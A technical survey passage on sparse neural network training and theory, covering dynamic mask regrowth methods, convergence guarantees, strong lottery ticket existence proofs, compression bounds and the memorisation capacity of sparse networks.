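Dense networks have far more weights than they need to fit their data, which researchers call over-parameterisation and credit with making training easier. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, argued that a sparse network can get the same benefit over time. In their account, what matters is how many different weights training has tried by the end, not how many exist at once. They call this in-time over-parameterisation and measure it by

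$$R_s=\frac{\lVert\theta^1\cup\theta^2\cup\dots\cup\theta^u\rVert_0}{\lVert\theta\rVert_0},$$

where $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^u$ are the successive sets of active weights and $\theta$ is the full set. $R_s$ is the share of all possible connections that have been active at some point. With a static mask it equals the density. With 5% density and half the connections replaced at random each time, a short calculation gives about 93% after 100 changes of mask.

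Trying a new connection can help only if its weight trains long enough to survive the next deletion. Liu and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers by varying the interval between mask changes in SET. As they shortened the interval, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. In two of the networks, changing the mask every 10 or 30 steps activated every possible connection at some point during training, but accuracy was still much lower than with a static mask.

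They then kept the interval long and trained for longer. Accuracy kept rising with $R_s$ and passed that of the dense network, which did not improve with the extra training. Longer training alone does not explain the gain, because sparse networks trained for just as long did much worse if they stopped changing their masks early. However, this control does not separate the effect of trying more weights from that of having more chances to adapt the mask to the data, since both increase together.

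Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with RigL, changing connections every 4000 steps and using batches of 64 images. At 90% sparsity, this raised RigL's accuracy from 73.0% to 73.8%, with 83% of connections tried during training. Doubling the training time raised it to 75.5%. At 80% sparsity and double the training time, accuracy reached 76.9%, equal to the dense network's, with 84% as many operations. Evci and colleagues had used batches of 4096, so the two studies differed in batch size as well as in the number of connections tried.

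Huang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Sparse Training via Balancing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, found that gradients at the moment of regrowth can be misleading. In a VGG-19 classifier, many weights with small gradients at step 1000 had become important by step 2000. They therefore score each empty position by

$$|g|+c\,\frac{\ln t}{N+\varepsilon},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $t$ the training step, $N$ a count of how often the weight has been active, $c$ sets the size of the bonus and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The bonus favours weights that training has never tried. On CIFAR-10, it improved on RigL by 0.5 to 0.9 points at sparsities of 90% to 98%.

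Other results suggest that coverage is only a partial explanation. In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, trying 24% of the connections instead of 6% raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 93.9%, and trying 35% gave 93.8%. RigL tries fewer connections than SET because the gradient keeps leading it to similar ones. It did worse than SET in long runs of a small network but better on ImageNet, probably because SET's random search takes too long to find the useful connections in a large network.

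### Regrowth from the network's shape

Cannistraci-Hebb training chooses new connections without using gradients. It looks only at which neurons are already connected, following the idea from neuroscience that neurons in the same local group tend to link up. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, made it cheap enough for language models. To score a missing connection between $u$ and $v$, they take the nodes on paths of three connections from $u$ to $v$, and add up

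$$\sum_z\frac{1+\text{links of } z \text{ inside this group}}{1+\text{links of } z \text{ outside it}}.$$

A node with three links inside the group and one outside adds 2 to the score, while one with the numbers reversed adds 0.5.

Always adding the highest-scoring connections fails because the method soon deletes and restores the same ones. In a language model with 60 million parameters at 90% sparsity, this method stopped trying new connections after about 1000 of 5000 steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose connections at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. This worked better than both always adding the highest-scoring connections and purely random regrowth, even though random regrowth does not get stuck repeating the same connections.

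With 5% of the connections, their method beat dense transformers on two small translation tasks, and with 30% it beat a dense language model with a billion parameters. The translation models used a variant that starts denser and removes connections during training, so training them required more than 5% of the connections.

### Cheaper alternating phases

Gradual pruning and AC/DC both start with every connection active, so $R_s$ equals 1 for both and cannot explain the differences between them. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the dense phases add. In a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, many of the weights that came back in a dense phase were near zero but had large gradients, so they could grow and displace others from the mask. Most weights in the final network reached their final signs during the dense warm-up, and most of the rest did so in later dense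 phases. This fits the earlier evidence that a mask needs the right signs.

If the dense phases matter mainly for these weights, training need not update all the others. Nittala and colleagues cut the dense phases from ten epochs to three with little loss of accuracy. They then replaced them with a sparse version, which they call Alternating Rewiring Compression (ARC):

1. Train densely for a warm-up period, then prune to the target sparsity.
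2. Train the remaining weights with the mask fixed.
3. Add the inactive weights with the largest gradients, and train both sets together.
4. Keep the largest weights, and return to step 2.

Unlike RigL, ARC keeps the old connections while the new ones grow, so a new weight does not have to replace an old one immediately. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 95% sparsity, they report:

| Method | Test accuracy | Training operations, dense = 1 |
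|---|---|---|
| RigL | 69.7% | 0.13 |
| AC/DC | 73.1% | 0.53 |
| ARC, returning weights keep their old values | 72.1% | 0.23 |
| ARC, returning weights start at zero | 73.1% | 0.24 |

If a pruned weight returns at zero, the current gradient can set its sign. In a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters at 80% sparsity, ARC reached a perplexity of 21.3, compared with 23.0 for AC/DC and 23.1 for RigL. Each method was run once.

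Peste and colleagues had suggested that dense phases may be necessary for good accuracy. ARC shows that the later dense phases are not necessary, at least in these models, but it still begins with dense training, when most of the weights' final signs settle. Its peak memory use is therefore that of a dense network unless this warm-up can also be removed. The savings in operations are also theoretical, since the experiments used dense matrices with masks.

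### Which weights to drop, and how far the masks agree

*Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (Nowak, Grooten and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for deleting weights in about 7000 runs, mostly on image classifiers. The simplest rule ranks weights by their size $|\theta|$. Others add the size of the gradient to $|\theta|$, or multiply or divide $|\theta|$ by it. Most rules gave similar accuracy, with differences mainly at densities of 20% or less, where the simplest rule did best on average. Dividing by the gradient did better in denser networks. Multiplying by it, which is SNIP's score, gave the worst result on ImageNet. The mask did not need to change often, and a ResNet-56 did very well with one change about every 16 epochs. This seems to conflict with a strong form of the coverage argument.

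Nowak and colleagues compared masks using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two masks share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two unrelated random masks at 20% density score about 0.11. After training, each mask was about as different from its starting mask as an unrelated random mask would be. Deletion rules based mainly on weight size chose nearly the same weights to delete and ended with fairly similar masks when they started from the same one.

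Masks from different starting points are harder to compare, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. In their topology study, Liu and colleagues pair up the neurons of two networks, layer by layer, so that their incoming connections match as closely as possible, and then measure the remaining difference. The masks SET produced were still very different after this matching, but the networks had similar accuracy. There appear to be many good masks, so a method does not have to find a particular one.

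### What the convergence proofs cover

Gradient descent on a fixed network adjusts continuous weights, and under standard conditions small enough steps keep lowering the loss. Changing the mask, which determines which connections exist, is a combinatorial choice, and deleting a weight can raise the loss. In 2021 Mocanu and colleagues listed as an open question whether training that both adjusts weights and changes the mask always converges.

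Peste and colleagues proved a result for a simplified version of AC/DC, called iterative hard thresholding. Each step updates all the weights and keeps only the $k$ largest:

$$\theta_{t+1}=T_k(\theta_t-\eta g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the estimated gradient and $T_k$ sets the other weights to zero. The loss gets close to its global minimum, up to an error caused by noise in the gradients, if four conditions hold:

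- The gradient estimates are right on average and have limited variance.
- Some global minimum has only $k^*$ non-zero weights.
- The gradient does not change too fast along sparse directions, with a limit set by a constant $\beta$.
- Wherever the loss $f$ is above its minimum $f^*$, the largest $k^*$ entries of the gradient are big enough. In the form used by Nittala and colleagues, $\lVert T_{k^*}(\nabla f)\rVert^2\ge 2\alpha(f-f^*)$.

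The last condition rules out poor local minima in the full network. A masked network can still get stuck when it holds, because the large gradient entries may lie outside the mask, but the update takes those entries into account and can move the mask to include them. Without this condition, the proof shows only that the method finds a sparse point where the gradient is small.

The theorem also requires $k$ to be at least a constant times $k^*(\beta/\alpha)^2$. If $\beta/\alpha$ is 10 and the constant is at least 1, the network needs at least 100 times as many weights as the sparsest solution. If that solution uses 1% of the weights, the guarantee applies only to a dense network. The theorem is evidence that the approach is sound, but it does not predict how sparse a network can be.

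Nittala and colleagues extended the proof to updates that use only the gradients of the active weights and the largest gradients among the inactive ones. Their guarantee holds only under the additional assumption that the ignored part of the gradient is small enough.

For drop-and-grow methods, Huang and colleagues proved that after $Q$ changes of mask the average squared gradient is of order

$$\frac{G}{\sqrt Q}+\frac{\tau^2}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbb{E}\lVert W^{[q]}\rVert^2.$$

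Here $G$ depends on the gradient noise and the starting weights, $W^{[q]}$ is the set of weights at round $q$, and $\tau^2$ is an upper limit on the share of the squared weights that a mask removes. The first term shrinks with training, but the second does so only if $\tau$ is zero, as it is for a dense network. The proof assumes smoothness and limited noise but nothing about the rule for choosing new connections, so it cannot explain why exploring more weights helps.

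Other proofs have similar limits. *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback* (2020) lets pruned weights return when the mask changes. *MAST* (2023) notes that its convergence analysis requires all gradients to be bounded in size, which excludes many losses. *Effective Model Sparsification by Scheduled Grow-and-Prune Methods* (2021) comes closest to a theoretical counterpart of in-time over-parameterisation. Its method makes one part of the network dense at a time and then prunes it again. The proof guarantees only that training gets near a point with zero gradient, and it depends on cycling through every part so that all weights train in each round.

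## Functions that sparsely connected networks can represent

A sparse network can train badly even when an accurate set of weights exists under its mask. Approximation theory describes only how closely the best network of a given kind can match a target function, regardless of how its weights are found.

### How many connections a function needs

Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, treated a network as a compressed file to find the minimum number of connections it needs to approximate any function in a given class to within an error $\varepsilon$. Let $\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the number of bits needed to describe any function in the class to that accuracy. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\ell(\varepsilon)$ grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^*$ is larger for simpler classes. For functions of $d$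 variables with $s$ derivatives, $\gamma^*=s/d$.

Listing the position and value of each weight describes a network with $M$ non-zero weights in at most about $M\log M\cdot\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. If networks with too few weights could approximate the whole class, these lists would describe its functions in fewer than $\ell(\varepsilon)$ bits, the minimum needed for error $\varepsilon$. $M$ must therefore grow at least about as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma^*}$. For functions with two derivatives, halving the error takes about twice as many connections with two variables and about 1000 times as many with twenty.

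The argument needs a limit on the size and precision of the weights. Without one, a network of fixed size with a specially built activation function can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely by using enormous weights. Bölcskei and colleagues proved that, with this limit, sparse networks reach the minimum for a broad family of function classes, including those that wavelets (short, localised waves) describe efficiently. In their experiments, ordinary gradient training came close to the best possible rate.

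The lower bound applies to both dense and sparse networks because it counts non-zero weights regardless of their positions. Specifying those positions lengthens the network's description by only the $\log M$ factor. By this measure, a sparse network can outperform a dense one with the same number of non-zero weights by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Targets built from small steps

Networks usually learn from noisy examples, and extra weights can then hurt because they fit the noise. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied how fast the error can fall as the number of examples $n$ grows. If we know only that the target has $d$ inputs and smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), no method can reduce the squared error faster than $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. At that rate, with $\beta=2$ and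 $d=100$, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data.

Schmidt-Hieber therefore assumed that the target is a chain of simpler functions,

$$f_0=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\dots\circ g_0,$$

in which each component of $g_i$ has smoothness $\beta_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. The best possible rate is then

$$\phi_n=\max_i\, n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},\qquad \beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{j>i}\min(\beta_j,1).$$

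The total number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent. The hardest step determines the rate, and $\beta_i^*$ accounts for later steps that are rough enough to reduce the effective smoothness of earlier ones. If every step has smoothness 2 and depends on two variables, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data, however many inputs there are.

The theorem states that a ReLU network reaches this rate, up to a factor of $\log^3 n$, if it has about $\log n$ layers and about $n\phi_n\log n$ non-zero weights, and if its training error is close enough to the lowest possible. This number of non-zero weights is large enough to approximate the target but small enough to limit how much noise the network fits. The theorem places no upper limit on the width, so the full network can have far more possible weights than there are training examples.

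Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer proved in 2021 that fully connected ReLU networks reach the same rates as Schmidt-Hieber's sparse networks, up to logarithmic factors. Their networks have either about $\log n$ layers and a slowly growing width, or a fixed width and a growing number of layers. For a million examples and steps with smoothness 2 that depend on two variables each, ignoring constants, Schmidt-Hieber's network has about 14 layers, is at least 100 neurons wide, and has about 1400 non-zero weights. Kohler and Langer's has 14 fully connected layers of 10 neurons, and also has about 1400 weights. Sparsity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the fast rate, and the total number of weights seems to matter more than their arrangement.

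These targets are easy because they are compositionally sparse, meaning that each step of the computation depends on few variables. This differs from weight sparsity, which is a property of the network rather than the target function. The product of eight numbers is compositionally sparse because it can be computed by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. A fully connected network can learn this. A network with sparse weights has an advantage only if its mask happens to connect the right groups of variables.

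A step may also depend on many variables if it is very smooth. In an additive model, $f_0(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the final sum involves all the inputs but is infinitely smooth, so the rate is that of a one-variable problem. Schmidt-Hieber suggests that tasks on which neural networks do well may have this kind of hidden structure, but he assumes it in his theorem and does not test for it.

He accounts for training with a separate term $\Delta_n$, the gap between the training error a method reaches and the lowest that any network in the class could reach. If $\Delta_n$ is larger than the ideal rate, it determines the test error up to constants. He does not bound $\Delta_n$ for gradient descent. The lowest training error is a minimum over all masks as well as all weights, so a method that trains one fixed mask may leave a large gap.

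### Building a weight from random numbers

In the original lottery ticket hypothesis, the subnetwork still has to be trained. Vivek Ramanujan and others conjectured in 2019 that a large enough random network contains an accurate subnetwork that needs no training. They had found a subnetwork of a widened ResNet-50 with random weights that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a smaller image classifier. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved the conjecture for fully connected ReLU networks, a result known as the strong lottery ticket theorem. If a random network is wide enough and has twice as many layers as a target network, it almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates the target, as long as the target's weights are not too large.

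The proof builds each target weight separately. Suppose the weight is 0.37 and the random network offers these eight numbers, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1:

$$0.81,\ -0.62,\ 0.15,\ -0.34,\ 0.48,\ -0.93,\ 0.66,\ -0.08.$$

Pruning all but one of the numbers leaves at best 0.48, an error of 0.11. Finding a single number within 0.01 of the target with 95% probability would take about 300 draws. Malach and colleagues' proof works this way, so the width it requires grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

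*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) approximates a target weight by keeping several randomly drawn numbers, which the network adds together. In the example, $0.81+0.48-0.93=0.36$, which is within 0.01 of the target. Eight numbers have 256 subsets, and each further number doubles the count. The number of draws needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target therefore only has to grow like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as George Lueker had proved in 1998 for the random subset-sum problem.

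The random network computes this sum with an extra layer for each target layer, which is why it has twice the target's depth. An input $x$ feeds intermediate neurons with random weights $a_i$, and neuron $i$ feeds the output with a random weight $b_i$. Among neurons with positive $a_i$, a positive input produces $\sum_i b_ia_ix$, so the mask must keep a subset of the products $b_ia_i$ that adds up to the target weight. Neurons with negative $a_i$ do the same for negative inputs. Different output neurons can use different subsets of the same intermediate neurons, so a layer with $d^2$ target weights does not need separate intermediate neurons for each weight.

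Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, also obtained a logarithmic bound, using a different method. They approximated each target weight by a sum of pieces of decreasing size, similar to its binary expansion. Uniform sampling rarely produces the smallest pieces, so they drew the random weights from a distribution concentrated near zero. They also dropped some of Malach and colleagues' restrictions on the target. The table gives the width each proof requires for a target with $l$ layers of $d$ neurons, with an example that ignores constants.

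| Proof | Width of the random network | Example: $d=100$, $l=5$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5\times10^{15}$ |
| Orseau and colleagues | $d^2\log(dl/\varepsilon)$ | 108,000 |
| Pensia and colleagues | $d\log(dl/\varepsilon)$ | 1,100 |

Pensia and colleagues showed that a two-layer network cannot be much narrower than about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if masking its weights is to approximate any $d\times d$ weight matrix to within an error of $\varepsilon$. A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ possible masks, and there are roughly $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d^2}$ distinguishable matrices to approximate, so $N$ must be at least about $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which gives this width.

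### How sparse a strong ticket can be

Pensia and colleagues tested the subset-sum step on a trained classifier of handwritten digits with 397,000 weights. They generated about 21 random numbers for each weight and used an optimisation program to choose a subset that approximated it. The resulting ticket kept the original accuracy of 97.19% but used 3.7 million random coefficients, more than nine times as many as the weights it replaced.

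This is a general feature of the logarithmic proofs. With so little excess width, the mask has to keep a constant share of the random network's weights. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out the cost of a sparser ticket by requiring every subset to have exactly $k$ members. From $n$ numbers one can form about $2^{nH(k/n)}$ such subsets, where $H$ is the entropy function

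$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The subsets must be numerous enough to cover all target values at the required accuracy, so $n$ must be at least about $\log_2(k/\varepsilon)/H(k/n)$. Natale and colleagues proved that a constant multiple of this number suffices for a fixed chance of success. Approximating every target value at once with high probability takes another logarithmic factor. Using smaller subsets requires more numbers to choose from: twenty numbers have 184,756 subsets of size ten, and the table shows how many numbers are needed to have at least as many subsets of each smaller size.

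| Weights kept per target weight | Random weights needed | Density of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 105 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 609 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 184,756 | 0.0005% |

Cutting the ticket from ten weights to three requires a random network about five times as large, while cutting it from two weights to one requires a network 300 times as large. Malach and colleagues' proof uses tickets at the sparse end of this range, and Pensia and colleagues' proof uses tickets at the dense end.

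The random network can be sparse from the start. *Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* (2024) describes a proof by Gadhikar and others that a wide enough network still contains strong tickets after random pruning. The search then covers fewer weights and so takes less computation.

### Removing weights and removing neurons

All the constructions so far remove individual weights. Removing whole neurons would suit ordinary hardware better, but Malach and colleagues showed that for a network with one hidden layer, keeping a subset of random neurons is roughly as powerful as fixing the hidden layer and training only the output weights. Known results show that a model with a fixed hidden layer cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron, but the proofs use a target neuron with a very large bias (a constant added to its input), which might have caused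 the difficulty.

Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* that neuron pruning still requires a large random network when the bias is removed. They approximate one ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs by pruning a random network that has one hidden layer, normally distributed hidden weights and output weights equal to 1. In high dimensions, neuron pruning needs at least about $d/\varepsilon$ hidden neurons to reach error $\varepsilon$, while weight pruning needs only about $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With 100 inputs and constants ignored, neuron pruning needs 10,000 neurons and weight pruning 900 at an error of 0.01, and a million and 1400 at an error of 0.0001. If the output weights are random too, the proven minimum for neuron pruning falls to about $\sqrt d\log d/\varepsilon$, which still grows like $1/\varepsilon$.

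Pruning whole neurons from a random network makes it hard to approximate a single ReLU neuron. Along a line through the input space, a ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of some point and sloped on the other, with a kink between them. The target has one kink, but every neuron that pruning keeps adds its own at a random place, so one of these has to fall within about $\varepsilon$ of the target's and the others have to cancel. Weight pruning avoids this problem. In the subset-sum construction, each intermediate neuron keeps only one input, so all the kinks for that input fall at zero, where the positive and negative halves join into a straight line.

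Errors accumulate across the layers of a deep network, so each layer has to be more accurate as the network grows. This makes an excess size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ impractical. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proved that structured strong tickets exist in convolutional networks, but the excess size is polynomial instead of logarithmic.

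### Compressing a trained network

Strong-ticket results show that a much larger random network contains a copy of the target network, usually with at least as many weights as the target, so they do not explain why pruning works after training. In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) instead studied when a trained network has a sparse version that computes nearly the same function.

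Their proof analyses a randomised relative of Optimal Brain Damage. The algorithm replaces a weight $w$ by $w/p$ with probability $p$ and by zero otherwise. The average stays $w$, so to first order the expected loss does not change. At each step the algorithm applies this to the weight whose replacement changes the expected loss least, and it continues until it has treated 99% of the layer. There is no retraining, and the proof assumes nothing about the data except that inputs are bounded. It also requires bounds on the weight matrices. Let $c_1$ be the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input, and let $c_2$ be the largest single weight after multiplying by the square root of the layer's larger dimension. A layer with many more inputs than outputs can then shrink to a density of about $p$ if

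$$\frac{\text{outputs}}{\text{inputs}}\le \frac{p}{99(1-p)}\cdot\frac{c_1^2}{c_2^2}\cdot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ depends on the permitted error. A similar condition covers pairs of layers that expand the signal and then contract it.

The condition fits the common observation that wider networks are easier to prune, and in El Cheairi and colleagues' simulations the pruning error at a fixed density fell as the networks grew wider. But the condition is very strict. For TinyBERT, a small language model, they measured $c_1\approx5.5$ and $c_2\approx28.4$. With these values, $p=0.1$ and a generous $\delta=1$, the layer would need about 24,000 times as many inputs as outputs, whereas the ratio in a typical transformer is four. The condition is stricter still for layers that expand and then contract. The theorem explains why width helps, but it does not cover the networks people prune in practice.

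A version of the theorem applies to removing whole neurons or convolutional filters. This is consistent with the result of Ferré and colleagues because here the neurons come from a network that already computes the target, and the algorithm rescales the ones it keeps.

### Finding the mask

Malach and colleagues pointed out that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask in every case. Learning the best two-layer ReLU network is computationally hard for some data. By their theorem, a random three-layer network contains a good approximation to that two-layer network, so efficiently finding the best mask would solve the hard problem. Ordinary training of weights is also hard in the worst case but often works, so this result does not rule out finding good masks in practice.

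The method in Pensia and colleagues' experiment requires the target weights, so someone has to train the dense network first. Given those weights, a computer can easily solve a subset-sum problem with 21 numbers, and the whole network took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Without a trained target, the mask has to be chosen using the data.

The usual method for finding a good subnetwork in a random network is edge-popup, introduced by Ramanujan and others. It gives every weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores. Gradient descent adjusts the scores while the weights stay at their random values. Natale and colleagues note that such methods generally need at least as much computation as ordinary training, since they compute gradients for a larger network. They also cite experiments in which researchers hid sparse tickets inside random networks. The results suggest that such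 tickets typically exist but that current algorithms struggle to find them.

Edge-popup also requires choosing how many weights to keep in each layer, and the existence theorems show only that some suitable choice exists. *Double-Scoring* (2026) calculates the number of possible choices by multiplying (number of weights + 1) across the layers. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, that is about two billion combinations. The right choice also depends on the starting scores, and if those are bad, there may be no choice that works.

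El Cheairi and colleagues' algorithm produces a mask, but it reconsiders every remaining weight at each step. A layer with a million weights would take about 500 billion loss comparisons, so the algorithm is mainly useful for proofs. Pham and colleagues, whose approximation theorem for graphon masks describes what pruned networks can represent, similarly note that standard pruning methods may never find Bölcskei and colleagues' optimal networks.

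## Storage capacity of a fixed number of weights

Randomly assigned labels lack the regularities that a network can exploit in a smooth target function, so memorising them tests how much information the network can hold. A sparse network can hold information in both the values and the positions of its remaining weights.

### What the positions are worth

The 1000-by-1000 layer in the worked example keeps 10,000 of a million possible weights. There are $\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}$ ways to choose their positions, and specifying one of them takes about 80,800 bits, or 8.1 bits per remaining weight on top of its value. (Storing a column number for each weight takes ten bits, because such a list also records an order that does not matter.) If $L_0$ is much smaller than the number of possible weights $N$,

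$$\log_2\binom{N}{L_0}\approx L_0\log_2\frac{eN}{L_0}.$$

Each doubling of $N$ at fixed $L_0$ therefore adds about one bit per remaining weight. With 10,000 non-zero weights:

| Possible weights | Density | Bits needed for the positions | Bits per remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 46,900 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 80,800 | 8.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 114,100 | 11.4 |
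| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 147,300 | 14.7 |

Gao and colleagues use a rougher version of this count, $L_0\log N$, to explain why a larger model with the same $L_0$ is more expressive.

The count also limits memorisation. Memorising one random two-way label takes one bit. If each weight is a 16-bit number, a layer at 1% density can memorise at most about 24 labels per non-zero weight, however it is trained. The weight's value accounts for 16 of these and the choice of its position for the other eight. The position bits can store labels only if the mask depends on the labels. A random mask fixed before training does not, so the limit falls to 16. Golubeva and colleagues used such masks when they widened ResNet-18, so the position bits cannot explain their gain in accuracy.

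### Worst-case bounds for deep networks

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the standard measure of worst-case capacity. It is the largest number of inputs for which a network can produce every possible two-way labelling by changing its weights. Only one set of inputs of that size has to meet this condition, so a high VC dimension does not mean that the network can memorise typical data.

Let $d(W,L)$ be the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that

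$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\le d(W,L)\le C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. Their upper bound covers any fixed pattern of connections, so it applies to a static mask with $W$ counted as the non-zero weights. A sparse network and a dense one with the same depth and number of weights therefore share the same ceiling. A particular mask can fall far below it, for example by cutting off most of the inputs.

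The lower bound comes from a construction that stores many labels in the digits of a single weight. To store the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, the network uses a weight whose binary expansion is 0.1011. The first layer selects the weight for the given input, and later layers extract the required digit. More layers can extract more digits, so capacity grows with depth. With threshold units, whose output is a step function, capacity grows only like $W\log W$ at any depth.

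A more detailed version of the upper bound replaces $L$ with an average depth that counts weights near the input more heavily. In a network with three layers of weights, a mask that leaves 8000 weights in the first layer and 1000 in each of the others has an average depth of 2.7. If the 8000 weights are in the last layer instead, the average depth is 1.3 and the bound is roughly half as large.

If the mask can also be chosen freely, the bound needs an extra term. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Deep learning with missing data*, showed that ReLU networks with $s$ non-zero weights in any positions, $L$ hidden layers and $p_0$ inputs have a VC dimension of at most

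$$6s(L+1)\log_2(3s)+2s\log_2(2p_0).$$

Their proof bounds the number of labellings each mask allows and adds these up over all masks. The bound therefore includes the logarithm of the number of masks, which is the position count above. The width does not appear, because $s$ non-zero weights can use at most $s$ neurons in any layer and the rest have no effect. Apart from the dependence on $p_0$, the masks contribute a term of order $s\log s$ and the weight values one of order $sL\log s$. In the worst case, choosing the positions adds little to what the values can store, particularly in deep networks.

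Theorems about memorisation reach limits similar to those from the VC dimension and allow more general inputs. *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation* (2023) reports that, ignoring logarithms, about $\sqrt n$ weights are necessary and sufficient for a ReLU network to memorise $n$ examples. For a million examples that is about 1000 weights, but the VC bound implies that such a network must be extremely deep, and each weight needs about 1000 bits to hold a million random labels. With 16-bit weights, counting bits shows that at least 62,500 weights are needed, or about 41,500 if their positions are chosen to suit the labels at 1% density. The theorems show that suitable weights exist but give no reason to expect gradient descent to find them.

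Some results also depend on whether zeros count as weights. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which studies memorisation that survives small changes to the inputs, gives separate bounds for all weights and for non-zero weights. It favours counting the zeros because computers usually store matrices in full.

### One neuron and random patterns

For a single neuron, the capacity for typical data is known exactly. A perceptron has $N$ inputs and answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of their weighted sum. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that if $P$ inputs in general position receive random labels, the probability that some choice of weights gets them all right is

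$$2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The probability that a perceptron with $N$ inputs can fit random binary labels on $P$ random patterns is one half at $P=2N$, and it falls more steeply with $P/N$ around that point as $N$ grows. With 1000 inputs, the probability is 99% for 1900 patterns and about 1.5% for 2100. A large perceptron can therefore store two random patterns per weight.

The VC dimension of the same neuron is only $N$, because with more than $N$ patterns some labellings are impossible. Between $N$ and $2N$ patterns, these are so rare that the neuron can almost always produce a randomly chosen labelling.

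Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 using a method from statistical physics. Each pattern rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the neuron reaches capacity when none of that space is left. Unlike Cover's formula, her method extends to neurons with constraints on their weights, including a limit on how many can be non-zero.

Removing connections at random until a fraction $\rho$ remains leaves the neuron with fewer inputs. It can then store $2\rho N$ patterns, still two per weight. Finding the weights is easy in this case, because the perceptron learning rule always succeeds if a solution exists.

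### Removing connections to suit the patterns

In 1990 Marcus Bouten and colleagues calculated the capacity when the choice of connections can depend on the patterns. Bollé and Pérez Castillo, in *Gardner optimal capacity of the diluted Blume-Emery-Griffiths neural network*, recover their formula as a special case:

$$\frac{P_{\max}}{N}=2\left(\rho+\frac{2u}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-u^2/2}\right),$$

where $u$ is the value that a normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds in magnitude with probability $\rho$. The expression in brackets is also the share of the total sum of squares carried by the largest fraction $\rho$ of a set of normally distributed weights. This fits the behaviour of the full neuron, whose weights at capacity are dense and normally distributed, according to *Sparse learning enabled by constraints on connectivity and function* (2024). By the formula, removing half the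 connections costs only 7% of the capacity if they are well chosen, compared with half if they are random.

The formula cannot be right for very sparse neurons, because it contradicts a bound obtained by counting masks. Cover's result gives the probability that a particular mask can store the patterns. Multiplying this probability by the number of masks gives the expected number of masks that work. If that number is far below one, almost certainly no mask works. The table compares the limits.

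| Density | Random mask, patterns per weight | Chosen mask, formula of Bouten and colleagues | Chosen mask, ceiling from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 25.4 | 16.9 |

At 1% density, the ceiling of 13.2 labels per weight comes from 8.1 bits for the positions and 5.1 for the values. The formula exceeds this ceiling because its derivation assumes replica symmetry, which means roughly that every pair of solutions is equally similar. Bollé and Pérez Castillo found that this assumption fails in their more general model as soon as any connections are removed.

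Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, instead count the masks that still work and place the limit where that number falls to one. A typical mask works up to $2\rho N$ patterns. Beyond that, exponentially many unusual masks still work until the limit. Their calculation also assumes replica symmetry, which they found fails above $2\rho N$, so their predicted limit is approximate too.

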